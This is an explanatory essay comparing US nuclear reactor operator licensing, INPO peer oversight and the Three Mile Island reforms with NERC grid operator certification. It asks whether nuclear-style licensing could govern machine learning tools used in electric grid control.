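# Nuclear-style operator licensing and oversight as a model for AI in electric grid control

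## How are reactor operators, grid operators and grid AI tools overseen today?

Nuclear-style licensing of grid AI would subject machine learning tools that help run the electric grid to the kind of government examination, advance approval and continuing inspection that reactor operators and their plants face in the United States. The grid here means the bulk power system, which includes large generators and high-voltage transmission lines but not the local wires that carry power down a street. System operators direct this network in real time from control centers. They match generation to demand, keep the lines within their limits, and decide what to do when a line or power plant goes offline without warning.

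The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses US reactors and the individuals who operate them. Grid operators face a lighter requirement, a certificate from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC also writes the reliability standards that their employers must follow, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves those standards. No agency licenses the machine learning tools that utilities have begun to use in grid operations. Whether one should, and whether nuclear licensing is the right model, depends a good deal on how the existing arrangements work.

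### The reactor operator's license

The rules for reactor operators are in Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Operators' Licenses* (eCFR, text of July 16, 2026). Anyone who handles a reactor's controls needs an operator's or senior operator's license, and anyone the utility appoints to direct the people at the controls needs a senior operator's license.

In Part 55, "controls" means only equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is roughly the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or die away. A mechanic who rebuilds a pump elsewhere on the site doesn't need a license, because the requirement depends on the work's effect on the reactor, not on the job title. Students and trainees may operate the controls without a license, but only under the direction and in the presence of someone who has one.

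A candidate's employer has to ask the NRC in writing to examine the candidate, certify that the candidate has finished the plant's training, and show that it needs another operator. By then the candidate must have carried out at least five significant control manipulations that change reactivity or power. These can be done on the reactor itself or on a plant-referenced simulator, a working model of that plant's control room that runs on the plant's own procedures. A physician also examines the candidate, and the employer sends the NRC a certificate of fitness.

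Candidates then take a written exam and an operating test. The written exam draws from 14 subjects, including reactor theory, core design, emergency procedures, and how control and safety systems fail. The exam for the senior license adds seven more subjects, including the limits in the plant's license. In the operating test, an examiner walks through the plant with the candidate and then watches the candidate work, normally at the simulator. The tasks come from a list of 13 items, such as reading and responding to alarms, running the systems that remove heat from the core, and working as part of a control room team.

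A utility may write, proctor and grade the written exam for reactor operators, and may draft the operating test, provided it follows the NRC's published examination standards and the NRC approves both in advance. The NRC will do this work itself if the utility asks, and can also take it over against the utility's wishes. A regulator that copied this arrangement for another industry wouldn't have to write every test itself.

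A candidate who fails may apply again after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

A reactor operator's license is not transferable and covers only the plant and controls it names. It lasts six years but ends at once if the holder leaves the employer. To stay active, holders must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before resuming licensed duties. Holders must also have a medical examination every two years and undergo drug and alcohol testing. The NRC can suspend or revoke a license for a false statement in the application, a willful violation, or any conduct it judges hazardous to safe operation.

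Requalification is probably the heaviest of these duties and the one least like the requirements of an ordinary professional license. Operators must complete an NRC-approved training program in continuous cycles of no more than two years for as long as they hold the license. The program includes a comprehensive written exam and an annual operating test, and operators must pass both. Under the default program, they practice up to 27 maneuvers and failures, depending on the plant's design, with 12 on an annual list and the rest on a two-year list. The annual list includes startups, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. The two-year list includes the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity, so practicing for automation failures is a normal part of the job. The NRC may approve a different program if the utility bases it on a systematic analysis of the operators'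 jobs.

The utility must also test the simulator's performance throughout its life, correct the discrepancies it finds, and keep each set of results for four years or until newer ones replace them. If candidates use the simulator for their five required manipulations, its models must replicate the plant's most recent fuel load.

A second NRC rule, section 50.54(i) of the same Title 10, prohibits the company that holds the plant's license from letting anyone but a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the controls, with the exception for trainees already described. If an unlicensed person manipulates the controls, both that person and the company are therefore in breach.

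Section 50.54 also sets how many licensed people must be on shift. The NRC published that requirement on July 11, 1983, four years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Unless a reactor is in cold shutdown or refueling, a senior operator must be in the control room and a second licensed person must be at the controls. *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (1995), an NRC notice to the industry, describes a lapse at a plant that was running at power. Both reactor operators on shift had left the room, leaving the senior operator with three unlicensed trainees, two of them at the controls. A trainee then realized that no licensed operator was supervising, and the senior operator paged one to come back. The NRC issued the notice even though the trainees were performing no licensed duties at the time, which suggests that it reads the rule literally.

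It is uncertain how long these rules will keep their present form. An executive order of May 23, 2025 directed the NRC to comprehensively revise its regulations and issue final rules by November 2026, according to the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In a February 2026 presentation, *The Future of Operator Licensing*, the NRC said it expected to release a revised Part 55 for public comment in April. Announcing a broader overhaul of plant licensing later that year, NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the agency's regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs."

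Part 53, which the NRC wrote for advanced reactors, creates a class of "generally licensed" operators. The eCFR text allows them to handle the controls at some plants, broadly those whose designs don't rely on an operator's actions to limit an accident. The utility trains and examines these operators itself and reports their names to the NRC once a year. Nuclear licensing requirements are therefore looser where safety depends less on the person at the controls.

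### The layers around the operator

The NRC licenses the plant as well as its operators. It reviews the design before granting the plant license, which sets the limits the crew must stay within. Under change control, the utility screens and documents each modification and submits the more significant ones to the NRC for approval before making them. NRC inspectors check the plant while it runs, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, sends people from other plants to inspect and grade it. "Nuclear-style oversight" means the combination of operator licensing, plant licensing, change control, inspection and peer review.

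For software, the surrounding layers of oversight may matter more than the license. An automatic shutdown system enters service without taking an exam, as part of a plant design that the NRC has accepted, and later changes to it must go through change control. These layers are also changing. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) listed the NRC's Reactor Oversight Program among the things the agency had overhauled in recent months.

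### The grid operator's certificate

NERC's six-page standard PER-003, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, requires three types of organization to staff their real-time control positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. These are reliability coordinators, which oversee a wide region; transmission operators, which run the lines; and balancing authorities, which balance supply and demand within their own areas. FERC approved the current version, the second, in November 2018.

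System operators earn one of four certificates, depending on their role, by passing NERC's exam. The broadest, Reliability Operator, is required at a reliability coordinator and accepted everywhere else. It covers eight areas of competence, including balancing, voltage, protection equipment and emergency operations. Narrower certificates exist for transmission operators, whose staff need competence in five areas, and balancing authorities, whose staff need it in four. Certificates expire unless holders keep up their training under the rules in a separate NERC program manual.

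PER-003 doesn't require a simulator test, a medical examination or a minimum number of shifts per quarter. It doesn't tie the certificate to a particular control room, so the certificate doesn't show that an operator knows the network they control. Its areas of competence don't include judging the output of software, although operators see nearly all of the grid through software.

The nuclear rules bind both the individual operator (Part 55) and the company (section 50.54), but PER-003 binds only the company. Auditors ask the company for a list of its control positions, the certificate numbers of the people who filled them, and the work schedules or logs that show who was on duty. Failing to put a certified person in any one of those positions counts as a "severe" violation, and the standard has no minor grade for it.

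PER-003 has its own version of the trainee exception in a footnote. Someone without a certificate may perform a reliability task under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility. The NRC's exception is mostly for people in training, but NERC's isn't limited to them. This arrangement may be the closest thing in the grid rules to a place for an AI tool, but the footnote covers "personnel," a word that ordinarily wouldn't include a program.

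NERC leaves most of what the certificate doesn't test to the employer, under another standard, PER-005. The second version of this standard, *Operations Personnel Training*, which British Columbia began to enforce in 2016, requires each company to list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability on its own system. The company must build its training around the list, and must review the list and evaluate the training every year. It must also verify that each operator can perform each task assigned to them. This version sets no minimum number of training hours, although some training vendors quote a figure of 32.

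On paper, Part 55 for reactor operators and PER-005 for system operators both describe a "systematic" or "systems" approach to training, in which the employer analyzes the job, bases the training on that analysis, checks whether people have learned it, and revises the training. The two differ in who does the checking and how often. A reactor operator passes an operating test every year in a program that the NRC has approved, while a system operator's employer must verify the operator's capabilities "at least once." A supervisor's check sheet with a name, a date and a task is enough evidence of that verification.

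Simulator requirements are also weaker for grid operators than for reactor operators. PER-005 requires emergency training with simulation technology only at companies that control equipment with NERC's Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits, or that have special protection schemes or operating guides for those limits. Exceeding one of these limits could set off a cascading outage. The simulation has to replicate how the bulk power system behaves, but not the operator's own control room, and operators don't have to pass a test at the end.

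Under PER-005, a company that adds or modifies a task on its list has six months to verify that its operators can do it. Suppose a utility installs a program that recommends how to relieve an overloaded line, and decides that this modifies an existing task. Its operators could use the program for nearly six months before anyone had to confirm that they could do the job properly with it. Because each company draws up its list by its own documented method, the utility might also reasonably conclude that the task hasn't changed, in which case the six-month requirement wouldn't apply.

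An outsider can therefore verify much less about a given system operator than about a given reactor operator. This doesn't show that system operators are badly trained. Many companies may far exceed the minimum, and leaving testing to the employer can work if the employer takes it seriously.

### The tools

Outsiders can verify even less about the software. PER-003 and PER-005 apply to companies and their staff, and neither requires a company to show anyone a machine learning model before giving it to a certified operator. NERC's cybersecurity standards cover some of the computers involved, but protecting a computer from intruders doesn't ensure that the software's advice is good.

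How much the absence matters depends on what the tool does. It matters least for forecasting, where a model predicts demand, or wind and solar output, hours or days ahead. In September 2024, six organizations that run power grids in Australia, California, Texas, Ireland, Denmark and Great Britain met to compare their uses of AI. Most were exploring machine learning for forecasting generation and for setting reserves, the spare capacity kept ready in case something fails. AEMO, the Australian market operator, reported that it had developed a Forecast Uncertainty Measure, a model that estimates how far a forecast might miss. Utilities also use AI routinely for forecasting. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), a report in the trade publication Utility Dive, found that AI was supporting demand forecasts and that the growth of AI was itself causing part of the new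 demand.

A forecast doesn't move equipment, but its errors can still cause harm. If a model understates the uncertainty in tomorrow's wind and the control center holds too little in reserve as a result, there may be a shortage the next day, when the options are fewer and more expensive. Still, people have time to compare the forecast with others and can later check it against the actual weather, which makes forecasting easier to evaluate than most other uses of machine learning on the grid.

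Decision support tools go a step further by recommending an action, but a person still decides and acts. The clearest current example is maintenance planning, where Wilden also reports that utilities use AI to rank the equipment that crews should see to first. Evidence is weaker for faster decision support, in which a tool advises a system operator during an event. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the organization that runs most of the Texas grid, states that such systems "can assist" its operators with real-time insights and recommendations. That statement describes what the technology could do and isn't evidence that ERCOT has deployed it. The federal energy laboratory NREL has been researching the same idea through eGridGPT (Electric Grid Generative Pretrained Transformer), a project that applies to the grid the type of language model that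 underlies chatbots.

In active control, the tool itself operates equipment, with or without a person's final approval. The grid has long used this kind of automation. Protective relays cut off faulty lines faster than any person could react, and control centers send automatic signals to generators every few seconds to hold the frequency steady. But engineers write the logic for these systems by hand and can test it against a specification, whereas an AI model put in charge of a circuit breaker would have learned its behavior from data.

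There is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a machine learning system operating equipment on the US bulk power system by its own decision. The uses that Wilden found in October 2026 were forecasting and maintenance, neither of which directly operates equipment. This doesn't show that no such case exists. A utility could be running a trial without publicizing it, and a battery owner might let a learning algorithm decide when to charge without thinking of it as grid control. But for now, a proposal to license active control by AI mostly concerns future systems, since the tools already in use predict and advise.

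Wilden reports that outputs vary in quality and cannot be audited, which holds back wider deployment. According to one expert in the article, most utilities could not trace afterward what information an AI system had taken in, how it had acted on it, or why.

Under PER-003, a utility must be able to show which certified operator worked each desk on each shift for the past three years or since its last audit, whichever is longer. But if that operator acted on a program's recommendation, the utility may have no way to find out what the recommendation was based on.

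## Why do advocates look to nuclear power, and did its oversight work?

Nuclear licensing exists to prevent that kind of gap. A company that runs a reactor has to show, for the whole life of the plant, that it understands the risks and keeps them under control. This appeals to people who want stricter rules for AI because it puts the burden of proof on whoever builds or runs the system. Currently, a utility can generally use an AI tool on the grid unless somebody else finds a reason to stop it.

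### The case for nuclear rigor

Heidy Khlaaf, who used to assess the safety of nuclear plants and is now head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, has made the comparison with nuclear power most directly. By 2023 many prominent people in AI were comparing AI to nuclear technology, often to argue that it could wipe out humanity. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), a TIME article, Khlaaf called that danger hypothetical and unproven but, as the title suggests, still took nuclear regulation as a guide, so it's possible to support nuclear-style rules without expecting AI to wipe out humanity.

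Khlaaf's complaint is largely about evidence. According to DailyAI's *The AI industry should learn from nuclear safety, argue experts* (2023), Khlaaf pointed out that a nuclear plant needs thousands of documents to certify its safety, covering individual components in detail. AI companies, by contrast, describe their models on short "cards." Khlaaf wanted developers to work through the risks systematically instead of listing them as they came to mind.

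In November 2025 Khlaaf and the engineer Sofia Guerra published a report for AI Now on efforts to speed up nuclear construction to power data centers. They argue that the industry's good safety record comes from safety practices and regulation that drew on the lessons of past accidents, not from radiation being mild or fission being simple. Guerra says that nuclear energy is "safe because we make it safe," a remark that appears in AI Now's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*.

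Some companies now want language models to draft licensing documents. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that the documents are only a means to an end, which is that "those responsible for the risks should understand and control them." The regulator checks for this at every stage, from site and design review through construction and operation to decommissioning. By that standard, a utility with a new grid tool would have to explain how the tool could fail and what the utility had done about each failure, even if the vendor had certified the tool.

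None of these arguments is about the grid. Khlaaf's 2023 article is about AI in general, and the 2025 report is about AI and nuclear power. Khlaaf came closer to the subject of control rooms when 404 Media asked about a presentation at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium. The presentation described future nuclear plants controlled by AI, with less than 5% human intervention in normal operation, and Khlaaf called the claims "quite concerning."

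The academic literature is also about AI in general. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four groups. Only one group covers domestic safety regulation. Some researchers in this group recommend "affirmative safety," under which developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below preset thresholds. Others want a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit, or a system for reporting accidents and near misses. Hatz found this group quite optimistic, although these researchers tend to want changes to the nuclear model because AI is opaque and its safety goals can be ambiguous. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, look to the nuclear industry's self-regulation, but their recommendations are for national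 regulators and the companies that build the most advanced AI models, not for utilities.

It is hard to find anyone in the grid industry who proposes nuclear-style licensing. In *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (2026), Dej Knuckey, a columnist for the trade publication RTO Insider, asks for "reliable AI" guardrails. These would require a tool to give the same answer to the same question, draw on structured technical knowledge, flag questions it couldn't answer, and let operators trace its reasoning to the source documents. Knuckey's model for a higher standard is spaceflight, where vehicles that carry people must meet stricter requirements than those that carry cargo. Most of the experts in the column work for GlobalLogic or Hitachi Energy, which sell technology to utilities, so it isn't surprising that they see a better product as the remedy.

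There is some evidence that the lack of an approval step for new tools causes problems in grid control rooms. Svensson, Osvalder and Borell (2024), in *Navigating the Future Control Room*, interviewed 16 people in the Nordic countries with experience of nuclear or transmission control rooms. Those on the nuclear side said that new technology had to be licensable and effective before a plant would adopt it, which slowed the process. Two people who worked in transmission said that new tools arrived so often and so fast that they were difficult to fit into the control room's routines. Two people's accounts are weak grounds for a policy, but nuclear change control addresses the problem they described.

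### Licensed operators at Three Mile Island

The case for copying nuclear oversight depends on whether that oversight worked, and the case for copying operator licensing also depends on whether licensing contributed to its success. The early history isn't encouraging about licensing's contribution.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, didn't want to license operators. The NRC's *Operator Licensing History* recounts that the commission's chairman told members of Congress in 1954 that plant owners should train and monitor their own people. Senator John Bricker objected that pulling the wrong lever might concern the public as well as the company, and Congress required licenses. The commission's 1955 rule required a test and a medical examination and left nearly everything else to the owners. Operators renewed their licenses every two years by showing that they had worked safely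 and competently, without taking another exam.

By the late 1960s, newer and larger plants ran for much longer without stopping, so their operators had fewer chances to practice startups, shutdowns and emergencies. Eleven of the people Svensson and colleagues interviewed expected more automation to turn operators into observers, which would create the same problem. From September 1973, nuclear operators had to complete a requalification program or pass another exam before renewing their licenses. Forrest Remick, a university administrator who had worked as an operator, trainer and examiner, still complained in 1975 that training relied on rote memory and aimed too much at passing exams.

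Four years later, on March 28, 1979, a pressure relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let coolant escape from the reactor. The pressure fell, as one would expect, but the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates coolant pressure, which made it look as though the system had too much water. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators cut it to a trickle. By the time they recognized the leak several hours later, the core was damaged beyond repair.

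These operators had properly qualified for their licenses. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, found that license candidates from Three Mile Island had scored above the national average on the NRC's exams and operating tests. The plant's training also met the NRC's standard, but the commission concluded in the *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* that the standard itself allowed "a shallow level of operator training."

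A candidate for an operator's license could fail the exam section on emergency procedures and still pass with a high enough average. The NRC had no criteria for the people who trained operators. Operators practiced on a simulator belonging to Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, which didn't prepare them for accidents with more than one failure. The simulator couldn't reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling coolant pressure, the combination that misled the operators.

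The manufacturer's trainers also wrote their courses on their own and had little contact with its plant designers. The Kemeny Commission considered operator training the clearest example of the problems with divided responsibility. The utility was legally responsible for the training but relied on the manufacturer for it. A utility that bought an AI tool and left the vendor to train its operators could end up in much the same position.

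The commission also made a more general criticism, that the NRC was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it hadn't given safety as a whole its primary attention. If the NRC labeled a problem "generic," meaning that it affected several plants, it could finish licensing a plant without solving the problem. Advocates of licensing should probably take this criticism seriously, because a regulator can work hard at issuing licenses and still miss the dangers of what it licenses.

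### What changed in training and licensing

The reforms after the accident went well beyond the operator's exam. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* lists changes to emergency planning, radiation protection and human factors engineering (designing equipment around the people who use it). According to Guerra and Khlaaf, engineers also learned from the accident that they couldn't estimate a plant's risk from its design alone and had to allow for human error in both design and operation.

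The NRC raised the passing grade on the operators' written exam from 70% to 80% and required at least 70% in every section, so candidates could no longer fail emergency procedures and still pass on a good average. It also required more experience and more simulator training. Each shift now needed two senior operators instead of one, plus a shift technical adviser with an engineering or science degree (or the equivalent) and special training in abnormal events. A year after the accident, a spokesman for the newly founded INPO told TIME that companies had previously trained people to run plants "as if they always ran correctly." Now trainees were given situations they hadn't anticipated.

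Other changes took years, and some of the arguments would probably come up again in any attempt to license grid AI. Two NRC commissioners wanted to require a bachelor's degree for senior operators, and one wanted it for all operators. A panel of six federal personnel experts advised strongly against this. They expected high turnover and the loss of experienced people without degrees, and found no evidence that graduates did better in similar high-stress jobs. The staff first leaned toward requiring full-scale simulators that copied each plant's control room, but then hesitated to commit utilities to one approach while the technology was still developing and cheaper models might do as well.

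The NRC also had trouble doing the regulatory work it had taken on. An internal audit in April 1983, four years after the accident, found that contractors were giving too many of the exams. The NRC had conducted no requalification exams and had approved license renewals automatically to avoid a backlog. Senior staff admitted there were problems but said they were less serious than the auditors thought.

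The largest fight was over who should control training. In 1982 Congress had ordered the NRC to issue training regulations or other guidance within a year. In February 1984 the staff proposed the "systems approach" to training that Part 55 now describes, with the NRC judging whether each utility's program was good enough. The industry was already building its own accreditation program through INPO, and INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, warned that a rule would "end the march to excellence." The worry was that companies would do only what the rule required.

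That June the commissioners voted 3–2 for most of the industry's proposals on how much experience operators should have. The minimum was one year of some kind of experience for an operator and two for a senior operator. Victor Gilinsky, who dissented, called this approach "feeble" and wrote that the industry wasn't yet capable of policing its own members.

Gilinsky's objection to leaving the judgment to utilities was reasonable. The NRC asked a panel of experts to estimate how much reviews of training would reduce the risk from operator error. The panel considered the possible benefit limited because each utility would decide whether its own training was adequate. NERC's training standard leaves much the same decision to grid companies today.

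Still, training did improve. In *Nuclear Worker Training*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of nuclear safety practice, called the path to the new rules slow and cumbersome but judged that it had led to real safety improvements.

### How INPO works

Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, soon after the Three Mile Island accident, without any instruction from the government. Its peer inspectors visit every US reactor about once every two years. About 13,000 experts had taken part by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, an account of testimony by James Ellis, then INPO's president. The inspectors give the plant their assessment and take good ideas back to their own plants.

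INPO keeps each plant's grade confidential, but the company's chief executive, who can find money and replace managers, hears the criticism in person. INPO's board consists of utility executives, so a company with a badly run plant has to face its peers. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or delay starting them, until they had fixed specific safety problems. The grade also affects what a plant pays for coverage from the industry's collective insurer.

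Insurance helps explain why competitors agreed to this. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, operators must buy as much private insurance as they can get. After a major accident at any plant, they also share in paying the claims that this insurance doesn't cover, which can mean a large bill even for an operator that runs its own reactor perfectly. As Reddy points out in an essay on AI liability, this gives every operator a stake in the safety of all the others.

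The inspections are now only part of INPO's work. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, explains that stations send INPO standardized data on equipment, events and power output. INPO uses the data to assign each station to one of four monitoring categories. Just under 70% of stations were in the category with the least intervention, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030. When something goes wrong at one station, INPO sends a report and recommendations to the others.

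Accrediting training programs is the only INPO activity tied directly to NRC regulation. An accrediting board reviews each utility's programs every six years. Five members decide each case, three of whom must come from outside the nuclear utilities, and the NRC checks the process every year. The 1984 dispute ended with the NRC licensing operators and INPO, the industry's body, accrediting the programs that train them.

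Place said that when utilities find new uses for AI, such as planning maintenance or searching incident records for patterns, INPO shares what those utilities have learned rather than telling them to stop. These tools don't run the reactor, and INPO might respond differently to one that did.

### Why the model is hard to copy

Ellis later gave a talk on why nuclear self-regulation works and why it can't be replicated. In the slides, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), Ellis credits INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on nuclear safety, industry support, accountability, and independence from both the regulator and the members. But the slides also list circumstances that no one can create by decree. The industry had been through an accident that threatened every company in it. It had a strong leader in William Lee of Duke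 Power, and companies got an ultimatum to join. Utilities mostly served their own regions and competed little, their technology was nearly identical, and they had no trade secrets to protect.

Some of this fits the grid fairly well, since transmission companies also tend to serve their own territories and already have a peer review program. It fits AI vendors much less well, because they compete for the same customers, build different products, and regard their models and training data as valuable secrets. Ellis noted that medicine, oil refining, and oil and gas exploration had all looked into copying INPO. An industry that tried to copy it after an AI tool failed on the grid would lack many of the advantages that nuclear utilities had in 1979.

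Even within nuclear power, the model may not last as new reactor companies enter the industry. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that several startups were reluctant to join INPO. Only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot program for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Oklo said it hoped to join that year. Aalo, Deep Fission and Last Energy left the possibility open without committing, and the other four either didn't reply or didn't say whether they would join. An adviser to Aalo said it was "too early" to commit before the NRC had decided how it would oversee very small commercial reactors.

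Scott Morris, a former NRC official who now works as a consultant, told Camacho that companies question anything that doesn't contribute directly to profit, and that newcomers haven't seen the reliability gains that older utilities attribute to INPO. Place told Gallier that new developers also want to keep their designs secret, and that INPO was drafting nondisclosure agreements so that it could talk to them.

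In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a member, Nuclear News reported in *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). TerraPower was already in the supplier program and wasn't one of the nine companies in the pilot, so its membership doesn't show that the reluctant startups have changed their minds.

The dispute matters more because the NRC is relying on INPO while reducing its own oversight. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does," and he has justified plans for fewer plant inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But INPO membership is voluntary, and if the new companies stay out, they could get less scrutiny from both bodies than today's plants do. Insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor, so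 they may push some of these companies to join.

### Did oversight make reactors safer?

US reactors run better than they did in the 1980s. Ellis testified that a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible annual output then and about 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average plant. Workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

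More direct measures of safety are also favorable. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports an average of almost zero significant reactor events a year for more than 25 years. Outside of tests, the average reactor activates its safety systems less than once a year.

These figures come from the overseers, who have an interest in the result, but shutdowns and output are fairly easy to count, and the changes are too large to dismiss. It is harder to tell from them how the risk of a serious accident changed. High output mostly measures productivity. It goes along with safety when a plant avoids breakdowns, but a company could also raise output by putting off maintenance. With around a hundred reactors, even a long stretch without a meltdown can't show precisely how unlikely one is.

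Working out which part of the system deserves the credit is even harder. The only study that Camacho cites, a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modeled INPO's effect on US reactors, found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That supports the claim that INPO helped, but the result depends on the model's assumptions, and it can't be checked against similar US plants outside INPO because every utility with a nuclear plant belongs. Every plant also has licensed operators, so simply comparing plants can't isolate the effect of the license either.

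Other things changed over the same decades. The NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site. Operators and managers gained experience with the same machines. From the late 1990s, many plants passed to owners that sold power in competitive markets and had strong reasons to keep them running. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that much of the rise in output during the 1980s came from demand catching up with an oversupply of power plants. If so, some of the improvement did not come from oversight.

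Devanney nonetheless believes that INPO accomplished far more than the NRC, and that plant operations wouldn't deteriorate if the NRC disappeared tomorrow. Devanney's reason is that INPO's inspectors were experienced operators who knew where to look and whose own industry would suffer from an accident. Devanney tells of a research reactor manager who planted a harmless error in the paperwork before each NRC inspection so that the inspector would have something to find. The manager worried much more about the insurance inspectors.

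The story is a single anecdote about a university reactor that didn't belong to INPO. Nieh's remark about intrusiveness better supports Devanney's view of the inspections, but it doesn't show that the NRC is dispensable. INPO has never worked without a regulator that can revoke a license. Ellis's slides describe self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient," and Morris calls INPO and the NRC complementary.

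Devanney's essay criticizes INPO as a monopoly controlled by large utilities, with dues about as high as a plant's liability insurance premium and no reason to weigh safety against cost. Devanney would instead have competing inspection firms report directly to insurers, as in shipping. This may or may not work for reactors, but it would be another way to inspect the whole plant and not just the people in its control room.

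There is better evidence that a personal license isn't enough by itself. About 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, a valve failed in essentially the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. By Devanney's account, the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, departed from the NRC-approved training, worked out what was happening and prevented any damage to the reactor. Nobody passed the lesson on to the rest of the industry, so the operators at Three Mile Island didn't know that a colleague had already solved the problem. They had good exam scores, but their simulator couldn't reproduce the problem. A harder exam might have helped them a little, but an accurate simulator or a report from Davis-Besse would have helped much more.

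## Can an AI system be licensed the way an operator is?

Anyone who proposes to license AI has to decide whether the license would cover the person who uses a tool, the tool itself, or the company that puts it into service. Each choice would prevent different mistakes. The Three Mile Island operators' licenses, for example, didn't cover the simulator they had trained on or the people who taught them.

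### The person, the tool and the company

Suppose a transmission line is carrying more power than it safely can. One way to relieve it is switching, which here means opening (disconnecting) another line so that power takes different paths through the network. This is usually cheaper than paying generators to change their output. But there are many possible combinations of lines to open, and a bad choice can overload another line or push voltages out of range. So the utility buys a tool that reads the state of the network and recommends which lines to open, and a system operator decides whether to open them.

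Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, built an experimental system from a small OpenAI language model for public safety power shutoffs, when utilities turn lines off to avoid starting wildfires. The model takes a summary of the lines that are out and selects up to three more to switch off. The researchers tested it on a simulated network with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Before fine-tuning, its plans failed in half of the scenarios, meaning that a full power-flow simulation, which calculates the flows and voltages a plan would produce, couldn't find a workable solution. Training on answers from conventional optimization software cut the failure rate to below 10%. A simple neural network trained on the same answers failed even less often, though some of its plans were expensive.

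If a regulator licensed operators to use such a tool, the exam would cover what data the tool uses, what it leaves out, and how to check a recommendation. That should screen out people who would act on a recommendation computed before the latest outage. The exam would do little about a flaw inside the model. "Open line 37" looks the same on the screen whether the advice is good or terrible, and the operator may have only minutes to find out which. NERC describes its existing certificate as a sign that operators meet "minimum qualifications," and the certificate does not assess the software they rely on.

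A license for the tool would depend on tests of one version for one use. No sensible regulator would have approved Chehade and Zhu's model before its extra training, however good the operators were. The regulator could also test a tool once on behalf of every utility that wanted to buy it. But a tool that passed could still give bad advice if a utility's data showed an open circuit breaker as closed. An operator could also misread an approved tool.

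The company's license would cover bad data. The regulator would ask whether the utility keeps its network model up to date, records what the tool recommended, and knows when the vendor changes something. In a summary of principles for AI, NAES, a power plant services company, similarly advises plants to assign responsibilities and set up vendor oversight before they buy anything. These checks don't show whether the model is any good, and a careful utility with excellent records could still install a tool that fails in conditions nobody thought to test.

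US nuclear regulation already licenses both the individual operator and the company, and it covers software under the company's license. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's framework didn't explicitly address AI. But AI would have to run on a digital platform, so it would have to meet the requirements for a plant's instrumentation and control systems. How strict those requirements are depends on what the system does and how much its failure would affect safety. At the time, plants were using AI only for work unrelated to safety.

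A nuclear regulator would therefore review an AI tool as equipment. Nuclear power has no process for an AI to pass an exam and receive an operator's license.

### Can an exam vouch for a model?

Exams are inexpensive, and people already trust them. The examiner asks a small share of the possible questions and infers that a candidate who answers most of them correctly understands the rest of the subject reasonably well. Long experience supports this inference for people. Someone who can explain why a pump fails in one situation can usually recognize the problem in another, and will still know it next month. The inference is less reliable for an AI model, which may do well on familiar questions and badly on unfamiliar ones, and which its vendor can change overnight by retraining it.

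In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave the language model Gemma 4 31B real NRC Generic Fundamentals Examinations. The NRC used this exam until 2021. It had 50 multiple-choice questions on reactor theory, thermodynamics and plant components, and the passing grade was 80%. The model is small enough for a utility to run on its own workstation, without plant data leaving the building.

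The model took 14 exams dated 2015 to 2021. Without extra training, it answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the exams. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 other questions from the NRC's question banks, with worked explanations by a stronger model, and let it look up passages in federal engineering handbooks. After these changes, it scored 79.8% overall and passed eight of the 14 exams. Hwang and colleagues point out that nobody would call a person with that record reliably qualified. The exam was also just one part of licensing and had no questions on emergency procedures.

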